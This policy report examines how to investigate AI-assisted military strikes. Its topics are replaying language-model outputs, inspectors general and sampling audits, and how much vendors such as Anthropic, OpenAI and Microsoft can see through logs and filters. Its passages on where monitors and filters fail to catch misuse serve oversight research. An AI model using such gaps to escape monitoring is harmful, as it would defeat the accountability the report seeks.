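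American forces have since faced two similar accusations, which show why investigators need to identify a specific cause. On the same day as Minab, an explosion at a sports hall in Lamerd killed 21 civilians, seven of them children, according to the House members' October letter. Weapons experts attribute it to an American missile, but the Pentagon denies responsibility. On 1 September, an explosion at a wedding in Kuhestak killed five people. According to press reports cited in the letter, one of six weapons aimed at a communications complex missed. A stray weapon calls for a different remedy from an outdated label. Unless investigators record the cause in each case, nobody can tell whether the Lamerd explosion resulted from an outdated label, as at Minab, a stray weapon, as reported at Kuhestak, or neither.

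### Re-running the model's part

Investigators cannot recreate the morning of 28 February for the officers, but they may be able to come close to doing so for the software. They would give the preserved system the same inputs, check whether it produces the same output, and then change one input at a time. This is easy if Maven merely sorted a database and someone kept a copy of that day's version. Vision models are also fairly simple to re-run, since the same model gives almost exactly the same detections for the same image.

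Language models are harder to investigate, partly because companies replace them every few months. An investigator needs the exact version, which means the file of numerical settings (the weights), the software that ran it and the options in use. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that does not guarantee a copy of the version on a classified network. The Pentagon said it had frozen its copy of Claude early in the war and then began replacing it. If technicians deleted the frozen copy when they finished, investigators have lost the best evidence of any part Claude played.

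Randomness is the next obstacle. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, or token, and the software normally draws one at random. Operators can set it to always take the most likely token, but even this doesn't ensure identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explains why. With the random draw switched off, the team asked the same model one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because a server handles requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server, and the rounding errors change with the size. The team rewrote the calculation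 so that all 1,000 answers came out the same, though it ran more slowly. The variation in their test was harmless, but in a target file it might decide whether a paragraph contains the word "former".

The most common problem is probably that the full prompt was not saved. An analyst's question may be a dozen words out of the many thousands that reach the model, because the integrator's software adds standing instructions, reports retrieved by a search, and earlier parts of the conversation. Without a log of the whole text, nobody can reproduce the request. The records the software searches also change. After a mistaken strike on a school, for example, a conscientious officer will correct the database, and an investigator who repeats the request a month later would get the right answer and might wrongly clear the system.

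Running each version many times is therefore more informative than running it once. The table gives invented results for a site like the one in Minab, assuming that a language model had written the site's description and that investigators ran each version 200 times.

| What the model receives | Runs out of 200 that call the site a naval base | What investigators could infer |
|---|---|---|
| The full request, as logged | 188 | The wrong description was the normal result, not a fluke |
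| The same, with the date of every report | 150 | Dates alone would have helped only a little |
| The same, with the analyst's note of 2019 | 12 | The missing link between two databases did most of the damage |
| The same request, run on the corrected database | 0 | Only that the correction worked |

If the first row had been zero, the model's error would be rare but could still matter. Zero errors in 200 runs means the true rate is very probably below 1.5%. At 1.5%, a campaign of 13,000 targets would still include 195 bad descriptions, in places nobody would think to look. The lesson for the command would be to check the descriptions, because no change to the prompt would reliably remove such errors.

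A re-run cannot show whether an officer read the paragraph or what the officer thought when reading it. To learn that, investigators still depend on interviews and on the log of how long each file stayed open.

### Whether a military can judge itself

Critics object that none of this helps if the army under suspicion runs the inquiry, and the Minab strike is strong evidence for their view. The officer who wrote the report came from outside Central Command, but Central Command received it and has kept it since April. Its chief, Admiral Cooper, commanded the campaign. He testified in May that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That description favours his own forces, but archived pages of the school's website place the school next to the compound. The men best placed to release the findings had been telling the public that the war was going well.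 Older evidence also supports the critics. None of the assessments in the files on Iraq and Syria that the *New York Times* obtained contained a finding of wrongdoing.

In 2014 Israel's General Staff set up a permanent investigative body, the Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism. A major general leads it, and its members come from outside the chain of command of the operation under review, so commanders do not choose their own investigators, as they can in the United States. It gathers evidence on what the army calls exceptional incidents and sends it to the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The mechanism can work fast. Within four days of Israeli drones killing seven World Central Kitchen aid workers on 1 April 2024, the army had published a summary, dismissed two officers and reprimanded others, including the general in charge of its Southern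 Command. But that case involved foreign victims and intense pressure from allies. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, examined 52 cases of alleged abuse between October 2023 and June 2025 and found that 46 had ended without a finding of fault or had no reported outcome. The Advocate General's lawyers also advise commanders on which targets are lawful, so they may have to judge strikes that they helped to approve.

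The military has evidence that outsiders lack. Its analysts identified the missile in Minab as American within a week. The 2019 note, the wrong label and the bypassed alerts all came to light because people with access to the files found and disclosed them. The UN mission could study the damage and interview Iranians, but it had no access to Maven. Outsiders without the files have to infer the effect of AI from casualty counts, as Shabibi (2026) did in *Maven's dawn* for Airwars and The Intercept. He found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's first algorithms arrived there in 2017, and he saw no evidence that the software had reduced it. His findings are useful evidence against claims that AI reduces civilian harm, but they cannot show that the software caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year.

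In both Kabul and Minab, the military's analysts had the essential facts early, and the failure came later, when senior officials decided what to say. This suggests that ending the military's control over when findings come out would be more useful than taking the investigation away from it. Central Command released the Kunduz report 209 days after the strike. By 5 December 2026, 280 days had passed since the Minab strike. Congress could require an unclassified summary within, say, 180 days and bar anyone who commanded the operation from approving the findings. Officials might respond with a thin summary, but even a page stating the cause and whether software contributed would have told the families in Minab, and every other command that uses Maven, more than the Pentagon has so far.

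## Inspectors general and other independent investigators

Inspectors general come closest to combining a military investigator's access to the files with an outsider's independence. They run audit and investigation offices inside federal departments. Congress created most of these offices under the Inspector General Act of 1978 and added one for the Pentagon in 1982. The Pentagon office signs its reports as DoD OIG or, since the department took the second name Department of War, DoW OIG.

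### Powers and limits of the Pentagon's inspector general

The Department of War's inspector general can open an inquiry without anyone's permission. DoW OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), a two-page memo opening an inquiry, told commanders that the Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles the office to any personnel and materials it considers necessary. The office can also subpoena documents from companies and, unlike most inspectors general, testimony from people outside the government. A Palantir engineer might therefore have to explain under oath how a search tool came to remove the dates from intelligence reports.

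The office publishes most of its unclassified reports itself. Its twice-yearly summary for Congress goes through the secretary, who has 30 days to forward it and 60 more to make it public, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*. A summary finished on 31 October may not become public until late January. If a problem is serious and urgent, the inspector general can write to the secretary, who must pass the letter to Congress within seven days. That procedure would suit a software fault that might be corrupting target entries in every command.

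However, the secretary can stop an inquiry. Section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code gives the secretary authority over any audit, investigation or subpoena that requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Almost any review of an AI-assisted strike would need operational plans and intelligence. If the secretary blocks an inquiry, the inspector general must tell the relevant committees of Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must send them reasons within another 30.

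Officials who merely decline to cooperate send Congress no such notice. In an evaluation of the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan, DoW OIG (2026) reported that policy officials refused to let its staff observe a meeting of the plan's steering committee or use the online tool that tracked progress. The officials said the tool's data were too poor to be worth reviewing. The office finished the evaluation without this evidence.

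An inspector general also cannot punish anyone or force a department to accept a recommendation. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth sent colleagues details of imminent air strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app, and that December the inspector general concluded that he had put the operation at risk. The only recommendation in DoD OIG (2025) was that a security office at Central Command review how it marks classified information. The inspector general had recommended better training for senior officials in a separate report. The inspector general's office could do little more, since Hegseth headed the department it served.

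### The other American watchdogs

A single strike can draw on several agencies, each with its own watchdog.

| Office | Who can remove its head | Who can block an inquiry | What it could examine in an AI-assisted strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | President | Secretary of Defense | Any military unit, and contractors by subpoena |
| Army, Navy and Air Force inspectors general | The service's civilian head | The same person | Their own service |
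| CIA inspector general | President | CIA director | The CIA's strikes and the intelligence it supplied |
| Inspector general of the intelligence community | President | Director of National Intelligence | Programmes that several intelligence agencies share |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Nobody, though agencies can withhold some intelligence records | Spending, purchasing and testing |

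The service inspectors are serving officers. Lieutenant General Said, for example, reviewed the Kabul strike while reporting to the leaders of the Air Force.

The CIA's inspector general produced one of the most useful American reviews of mistaken targeting. From 1995, CIA surveillance planes helped the Peruvian air force find aircraft suspected of carrying drugs. In April 2001 the Peruvians shot down a small plane carrying American missionaries, killing Veronica Bowers and her baby daughter. CIA officers described this as a single lapse in a well-run programme. The inspector general also reviewed the earlier shootdowns and found in 2008 that crews had routinely skipped required steps for identifying aircraft and warning their pilots, and that the agency had misled Congress about it. A review of the April 2001 shootdown alone could have supported the CIA's account. The public learned of the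 findings because a congressman released excerpts.

The GAO works for Congress. It is the most secure office in the table because its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. However, it mostly examines programmes, and the CIA has long resisted its audits. In 2022 it counted at least 685 military AI projects, from an inventory that left out classified ones. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and had not identified which staff made up its AI workforce. A department that cannot list its AI projects will struggle to say which of them contributed to a strike.

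### Audits of Maven and of civilian harm

The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Project Maven as a procurement programme. A 2020 audit found that military units and contractors working on AI had not consistently protected their data and technology. An evaluation published in January 2022 examined how Maven's programme office monitored its contractors, and mainly faulted the office for not documenting its procedures. Neither report assessed whether Maven's detections were accurate.

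In May 2021 the office examined strikes more directly. According to its own later summary, it found that Central Command and its subordinate commands had followed the procedures for choosing and striking targets, but that reviews of reported civilian casualties "may contain administrative errors and omissions". Seven months later the *New York Times* published the casualty files that cast doubt on those reviews. The evaluators had checked whether staff followed the procedures, but staff can do so and still bomb the wrong building.

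That November, the newspaper had also reported on a strike at Baghuz, in Syria, that killed dozens of people in March 2019. An Air Force lawyer had reported a possible war crime to the inspector general. According to the *Times*, the office delayed its report and cut every mention of the strike. Gene Tate, an evaluator who objected, said the office then forced him out. An Army review in 2022 found no violation of the law of war. Whatever the truth about Baghuz, the complaint predates the mass dismissals of 2025, so they do not fully explain the inspector general's silence on hard cases.

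The evaluation in which officials refused access came out in May 2026. The 2022 civilian-harm plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, and the Pentagon had completed none of the objectives by the September 2025 deadline. In February 2025 most objectives had been more than half done. Then the Army and the policy office proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme, and commands began winding it down before Hegseth announced a decision. The Army stopped paying for a database of standardised civilian-harm reports that was due to open in October 2025. The inspector general recommended that the department make a plan to comply with the law. The under secretary for policy did not agree that it needed one, and the recommendation remains unresolved.

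Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* treated the evaluation as proof that the Pentagon was violating its policy and federal law, but the inspector general's office wrote only that the department "may not comply". A former chief of harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the cuts, according to The Intercept (2026). I think that charge is too strong, because the evaluators plainly listed what had stopped. Their timing was a bigger weakness. They began in October 2024 and published 19 months later, by which time most of the staff had left and the war in Iran had started.

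Another report may bear more directly on AI, but the public cannot read it, and the DoD OIG website offers no redacted version. On 17 February 2026, eleven days before that war, the office issued an advisory urging the Pentagon to standardise its targeting terms and adopt better targeting practices. The evaluation of the civilian-harm plan refers readers to the advisory on several gaps, including one in the wording that staff use for levels of certainty. If an intelligence analyst and a strike cell mean different things by "high confidence", a language model that accurately copies the phrase from one to the other will still mislead the reader.

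### Inspectors in the boat strikes and the Iran war

Section 419 of Title 5 requires the chair of the council of inspectors general to name a lead inspector general for any overseas military operation that lasts, or is expected to last, more than 60 days. The lead inspector general comes from the Pentagon, the State Department or the US Agency for International Development, and reports to Congress and the public every quarter.

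On 12 May 2026, 73 days into the Iran war, the council named the Pentagon's inspector general to lead oversight of it, but the office did not announce this until 3 June, according to Government Executive (2026). In a letter her office published that May, Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, reminded the council's chair that the law allows 30 days to name a lead.

The first report, the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), came out in September. Its chapters cover the mission and its resources, American losses, and diplomatic and economic activity. Associated Press' *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles, military bases* (2026) called it the fullest official accounting so far of American deaths, spending and damage from the war. None of the findings AP reported concerned AI or Iranian civilians. The contents reflect the law's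 purpose, which is to tell Congress what the United States spends and loses in a war. Congress has not amended the law to require reporting on how forces chose their targets.

The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026) covers the boat strikes from April to June 2026. American forces struck at least 19 vessels and killed an estimated 56 people that quarter, up from 12 vessels and 40 people the quarter before. The inspectors took these figures from the Pentagon's public statements because Southern Command said it could not give them a releasable list of strikes. They also state that they have not audited the information that agencies supply. They cite a general's testimony that the military chooses targets by considering what the people aboard are doing and whether they belong to a designated group, but they name no software. A Southern Command spokesperson declined to say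 whether Maven played a part, according to theiceman's Substack post *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*.

By the end of June, the inspectors general had completed no audit or evaluation of the boat campaign, but the Pentagon's office had opened two reviews that could involve AI. One will examine whether forces followed the six phases of the joint targeting cycle. Newsday (2026) reported that this review is self-initiated, has no public timetable and will not consider whether the strikes were legal. The other will examine how effectively Southern Command, its units and their contractors process drone video and other surveillance. The second review seems more likely to find that a model was used, since Maven was originally meant to sort such video, but the inspectors might not examine which detections were wrong.

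Section 419 does not cover short operations. The raid that captured Maduro would not have qualified by itself, and the main bombing of Iran stopped with a ceasefire after 38 days. The reporting requirement also lapses after the first fiscal year in which Congress appropriates less than $100 million for the operation. The boat campaign cost $173.9 million in a single quarter, so this is not an immediate concern for that operation. But software that lets smaller staffs find targets also makes campaigns cheaper, and a long drone campaign could fall below the threshold and no longer be reported on. Even when the section applies, the public may not see the reports. According to DoW OIG's *Overseas Contingency Operations*, the inspector general is reporting on an operation designated in January 2026 whose identity and reports are classified.

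### The 2025 dismissals and the present inspector general

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he had given neither. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the plaintiffs, reasoning that Trump could send the notice and dismiss them again a month later. The statute therefore gives inspectors little protection, because a president who follows it can still dismiss them after 30 days.

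The Pentagon had an acting inspector general for most of 2025. The Senate confirmed Platte Moring to the post in December, according to QOSHE's *Pentagon's watchdog named as Iran war lead inspector* (2026), and he still holds it. Trump nominated him and Hegseth endorsed him, which gave critics reason to expect little from him.

Moring's report on Iran is therefore the best available test of whether a removable inspector can publish something unwelcome. Hegseth had denied that the war was causing a munitions shortage, but Moring, citing the Pentagon's own acquisition office, wrote of "strategic inventory shortfalls". *Inspectors General Live!* (Goldsmith 2026) argues that the report was published mainly because Congress required it by statute. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, notes that Hegseth knew of the report well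 beforehand and might have tried to use section 408 against it. He would then have had to explain himself to Congress. In 2019 Trump told the acting defence secretary to stop similar reports on other wars. Glenn Fine, then the acting inspector general, replied that he had a legal duty to publish them and kept doing so. The White House later pushed Fine out, after his fellow inspectors had chosen him to oversee pandemic spending.

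In these cases, inspectors remained independent where Congress had fixed the subject, date and audience in advance, because failing to report would have visibly broken the law. Independence is much harder to judge when inspectors choose what to examine, because one who fears dismissal can avoid an awkward inquiry without anyone outside knowing. The munitions report embarrassed the secretary but did not accuse any officer of killing the wrong people, so it does not show that Moring would publish an equally blunt report on a mistaken strike. His two evaluations of Southern Command will be better evidence.

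Defenders of the president's power argue that an official with subpoena power inside the executive branch should answer to someone the voters elected. This has some merit, since an inspector can be lazy or partisan too. But the argument supports removal for stated reasons at least as well as it supports removal by email. Goldsmith also points out that the Supreme Court's recent decisions on presidential power might let a president override the inspector general law.

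### Australia and New Zealand

The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force is a standing investigator inside Australia's defence organisation but outside the chain of command. The minister appoints the Inspector-General and can end the appointment only on listed grounds such as misbehaviour or incapacity.

In 2016, after rumours of misconduct by Australian special forces in Afghanistan, the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force began an inquiry led by Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general. His team interviewed 423 witnesses and examined more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images. In November 2020 the inquiry reported credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people, and it referred suspects for criminal investigation. The first murder charge followed in March 2023.

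The inquiry could compel soldiers to answer even when the answers incriminated them, on the condition that prosecutors could not use those answers against them. This would suit an AI case, because an analyst who accepted a model's description without opening a source report has a strong reason to keep quiet, and no log records why the analyst trusted the description. However, investigators who want a prosecution must collect their evidence again from other sources.

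Brereton also found that soldiers had placed weapons and radios beside bodies and that patrol reports had repeated the false story. Senior officers had read those reports for years without suspecting much. An inspector who only reads target files could be misled in the same way. Software logs are harder to fake than patrol reports, but an analyst still types in the reason for a strike.

In August 2010, New Zealand special forces called in American helicopters during Operation Burnham, a raid in Afghanistan. Officers wrongly told ministers that a coalition inquiry had ruled out civilian deaths, partly because a New Zealand officer had seen only some of the American findings and misread them. In 2020, a government inquiry found that a child had probably died and that the defence force had given ministers and the public wrong information for years, but it found no organised cover-up. It recommended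 an Inspector-General of Defence outside the defence force, and Parliament legislated for the office in 2023.

Neither country offers a ready model for investigating lethal uses of AI. Both inquiries began years after the deaths, prompted by rumours or a book, and New Zealand's shows that an ally's inspector can know only as much as the Americans who hold the records. The United States could borrow the Australian rule on removal and the power to compel service members to answer questions without their answers being used to imprison them.

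### What an inspector would need for an AI case

Investigators first need staff who can test a model. Outside experts warn that even the Pentagon lacks the workforce and test facilities to check fast-changing AI systems independently, according to a summary on the Royal Australian Air Force website. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that independently tests weapons to about half its size. The Partnership for Public Service reports that inspectors general are also losing staff.

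Few engineers would be needed, however. If two engineers took a week to rebuild one request to a model, run it 200 times and vary the inputs, ten engineers could examine about 250 requests a year. That would be too few to check every strike but ample for the files in which an ordinary reviewer had already found something wrong. Inspectors could draw their questions from the GAO's 2021 framework for auditing AI, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring.

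Investigators would also need records that companies hold. A subpoena can obtain only records that exist, and the standard audit clause in federal purchases of commercial products does not require a company to create or keep any record it would not otherwise keep. The clause only lets the GAO examine records directly related to the contract. Many AI deals fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules. The Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI, for example, was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract for prototypes.

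Congress or the Pentagon could close the gap with a clause requiring the integrator, the model vendor and the cloud host to keep each version of the model and its standing instructions for a set number of years, preserve any logs they hold, and give inspectors access to an engineer who can explain them. Companies will worry about their trade secrets, especially the model's weights. Inspectors could address this concern by running the model on the classified network where it is already installed, without taking a copy. Storage costs would burden smaller vendors more than Palantir or OpenAI, so the government should probably cover those costs.

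Inspectors general can also learn of problems from employees. Under section 416 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, employees, contractors and former contractors of the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies can report an urgent concern to the Pentagon's inspector general. An engineer who noticed that the search tool dropped dates could lawfully report it this way, but only if he worked for one of those agencies. He would also have to recognise that a formatting fault could kill someone.

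### Sampling strikes instead of waiting for complaints

Complaints are a poor guide to where errors occur. When Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the attack on Venezuela in January, it found that Southern Command had no procedure for receiving such reports, according to The Intercept.

The Justice Department's inspector general set a good American precedent for drawing a sample. In 2019 the office found serious errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. It then chose 29 other applications to learn whether the case was unusual. For each application, the FBI was supposed to keep a file with evidence for every factual claim. The FBI could not find four of the files, and the inspectors found apparent errors or unsupported claims in all 25 of the others, about 20 in each on average. The Justice Department later said that only two of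 the 29 applications contained material errors, and that neither error would have changed the legal basis for the wiretap. Nobody could have learned from the Page case alone that most of the mistakes were minor.

A target entry resembles such an application because it makes factual claims based on reports. An inspector could check each sampled entry against its sources, recent images, lists of protected sites and the open internet. Sampling is difficult because errors are rare and may cluster. In a hypothetical campaign of 13,000 targets, planners had vetted 11,700 long before, and 0.2% of those are wrong. Software proposed the other 1,300 in the last few days, and 3% of those are wrong. About 62 entries are wrong in total.

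| How the inspector picks 300 entries | Bad entries expected in the sample | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 13,000 | 1.4 | 76% |
| 200 from the new targets, 100 from the old | 6.2 | Over 99% |

The second method finds more errors for the same work, and six bad entries might reveal a common cause where one would look like an accident. To estimate the error rate for the whole campaign, the inspector would weight each group by its true size. Otherwise the estimate would be far too high. The old targets must stay in the sample because the inspector's guess about which targets are riskiest may be wrong, as the outdated label on the school in Minab suggests.

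The inspector would have to draw the sample from the command's complete list of approved targets, including those that were never struck, and commands should not learn in advance which entries it will include. Officers can fairly object that auditors with no experience of targeting will second-guess decisions made in minutes. Putting former targeting officers on the team and judging each entry by the information available at the time would answer part of that objection. Delaying the review by a month or two would keep reviewers away from staff who are still fighting.

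Given how the reports on Iran came about, Congress should not leave this to the inspector general's discretion. It could require the quarterly report under section 419 to include a sample of entries, with a fixed minimum size, and extend the duty to operations shorter than 60 days. The public version would need to give only the number of entries checked, the number found wrong, the causes, and whether AI contributed to each error. If the secretary invoked section 408 to prevent the sample, the committees would learn of it within 30 days.

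## What a vendor can see of how its model is used

An inspector who subpoenas a vendor, or a senator who writes to one, can learn only what the company knows, which depends mostly on whose computers run the model. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers receives every request, while one that has handed over a copy may learn about a strike from press reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic has stated that Claude is "reportedly" the most widely used advanced AI model at the Pentagon, so the company apparently could not confirm its own customer's use of the model.

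### Ways of delivering a model

The computer that runs a model can log every prompt and output. Many companies also run automated filters, smaller programs that score prompts and outputs for signs of forbidden use and may block them. The table shows who controls the logs and filters in each arrangement. The rows on public cloud, government cloud and open weights describe common practice, though individual contracts vary.

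| Arrangement | Who holds prompts and outputs | Can the vendor's staff look? | Do filters run? | Who can update the model or switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | The vendor, or the cloud company that resells the model, often for a limited time | Yes, within the company's privacy rules; no clearance needed | Yes, and they can block requests | The vendor or the cloud company |
| Government cloud for unclassified work | The agency and the company that runs the servers | Sometimes, if the contract allows it | Often, with looser settings | The company, once the agency accepts the new version |
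| Classified cloud, model handed over (Claude Gov) | The government and its contractors | No, even with clearances | A monitor scores prompts but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores | The government and its contractors; Anthropic can only supply a replacement |
| Classified cloud, vendor runs the safeguards (OpenAI's account) | Not public | Cleared staff take part, but how much they can read is not public | Yes, and OpenAI runs and updates them | OpenAI controls the filters; who can switch off the model is not public |
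| Through an integrator (Claude in Maven) | The military, on a platform the integrator built | The integrator's cleared engineers perhaps; Anthropic's cannot | Whatever the integrator and the military install | The integrator and the military |
| Open weights on the customer's own machines | The customer | No | Only if the customer installs them | The customer; the vendor cannot recall a copy |

Even in the public cloud, the company that made a model may not see the prompts. The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft tells Azure customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say it had no partnership with the Israeli military while the military used its models heavily.

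Most of what is public about vendors' visibility into classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk because it might interfere with Claude during a war, so the company had a reason to say this. But the government offered no evidence to the contrary, and on 27 August a federal judge treated the point as undisputed in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

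That order describes the arrangement. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or its main contractor. Cloud companies and the department then test it before use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its usage policy limits the Pentagon only by contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

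Anthropic therefore learns mainly what its customers choose to tell it. It told the court that government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that the model made no serious errors, because users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. In the imagined clinic bombing, the staff would have had no complaint about a paragraph that read well and seemed to fit the file.

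A vendor can also ask how its model is used, but asking may be risky. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation that the court's order does not name. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) records that, at a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyer said the question alone had worried the contractor. He argued that no company executive had any business questioning how and why the military used the technology. The judge later found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the use. Other vendors will have noticed that the Pentagon cited the question as a reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk.

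### What is public about the Pentagon agreements

The July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, but did not commit the Pentagon to spend that much. Anthropic's ran for two years. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which lets the department use a model for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's ordinary usage policy forbids it. The wording also gives a vendor less reason to ask how its model is used, because a lawful use doesn't breach the contract even if it is unwise or mistaken.

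The Pentagon has not published the full agreements. According to Warren, those it announced in May with eight companies allow "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Nvidia publishes the weights of some of its models, so if it supplies one of those, it may see no more of the model's use than the table's open-weights row suggests. Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether the terms were the same for each company.

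Anthropic's terms are the best known because of the lawsuit. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The clearance lets Anthropic support secret projects, but it does not give the company access to the military's prompts.

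OpenAI says it kept more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which OpenAI published on 28 February 2026, quotes contract language allowing use "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The department may use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own filters. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI wrote that this setup would let it verify independently that nobody crossed its limits. On 2 March it added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

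If that account is accurate, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could, but its filters are not designed to catch a mistaken strike. The request about the clinic involves no Americans and no autonomous weapon, and a person approves the strike, so a filter enforcing OpenAI's three limits should let it through. The filters also process only text, so they might be unable to detect other software passing the model's answer to a weapon. OpenAI argues that autonomous weapons need a model running on the device itself, which its agreement excludes, but a weapon with a reliable data link could query a model on a distant server.

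Much less is public about Google and xAI. Google told the Associated Press in early 2025 that it was committed to AI "that protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security", but this statement did not address who can read the logs. According to a letter to Congress published by the American campaign group Common Cause (2026), OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their standard safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified ones. On 9 February, senators wrote to Hegseth to ask who could access the department's prompts, outputs and logs from Grok (U.S. Senate, 2026). xAI does not appear to have published an account of its safeguards or cleared staff comparable to OpenAI's.

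### What Senator Warner asked the companies

On 25 March 2026, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, xAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft's AI division and Meta with the same nine questions (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked which models each company had supplied, at what classification levels, and whether it had trained or tested them for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance. They also asked about human oversight, legal protections for Americans, and contractual or technical controls such as auditing and performance monitoring. One question was whether the company's usage policy let it "second-guess" or impede military decisions, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic.

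The senators asked how cleared engineers working with the military could alert "uncleared corporate leadership" to possible misuse, and they asked for documents to prove that such a procedure existed. An engineer who sees a secret target file is not allowed to describe it to a chief executive who lacks a clearance, so an employee can know about misuse while management truthfully says it does not. The senators also asked when a company would inform Congress of unlawful or unethical use, and whether its contract restricted it from doing so.

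Senator Warner's office (2026) gave the companies until 3 April to respond, and none appears to have published an answer. In July Warren sent questions to the heads of seven companies and to Hegseth, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Some companies may have replied privately, and a full answer about classified systems would have to be sent by secure courier, which Warner's letter allowed.

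### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dealings with Israel's Ministry of Defense are the best-documented case of how much a vendor can find out about the use of its technology. Reporters published the company's internal data, and Microsoft published its own findings several times.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, based on internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of October 2023 (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). By July 2024 the data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes. The military also made heavy use of transcription and translation tools.

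Cloud companies keep records like these for billing, and they are good evidence of how much a customer uses a service but poor evidence of what it is used for. A 200-fold rise from a tiny base may still be a modest amount, and the data did not show which OpenAI models the military had used. The storage figure is just as ambiguous, because the invoice would look much the same for drone video as for phone calls. The 13.6 petabytes could hold nearly seven million hours of drone video at two gigabytes an hour, or more than 200 million hours of phone calls at a megabyte a minute.

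An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then cross-checked the results with its own targeting systems. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, though the article does not identify the translation software. A Microsoft engineer watching a translation service could have seen the Arabic text and its Hebrew translation, but not the target list in the military's own system.

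In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an outside firm. Reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read company documents, and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The company also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry did on other companies' clouds. In eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*, Hossam Nasr, from a protest group of current and former employees, said these statements contradicted each other. Both statements can be true, but the places Microsoft could not look included the most likely ones for targeting software, so its finding offered almost no reassurance.

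Microsoft had seen more in the weeks after the October 2023 attack, when it gave Israel emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. To decide, its staff had to know what each request was for, which they did not need to know for an ordinary subscription.

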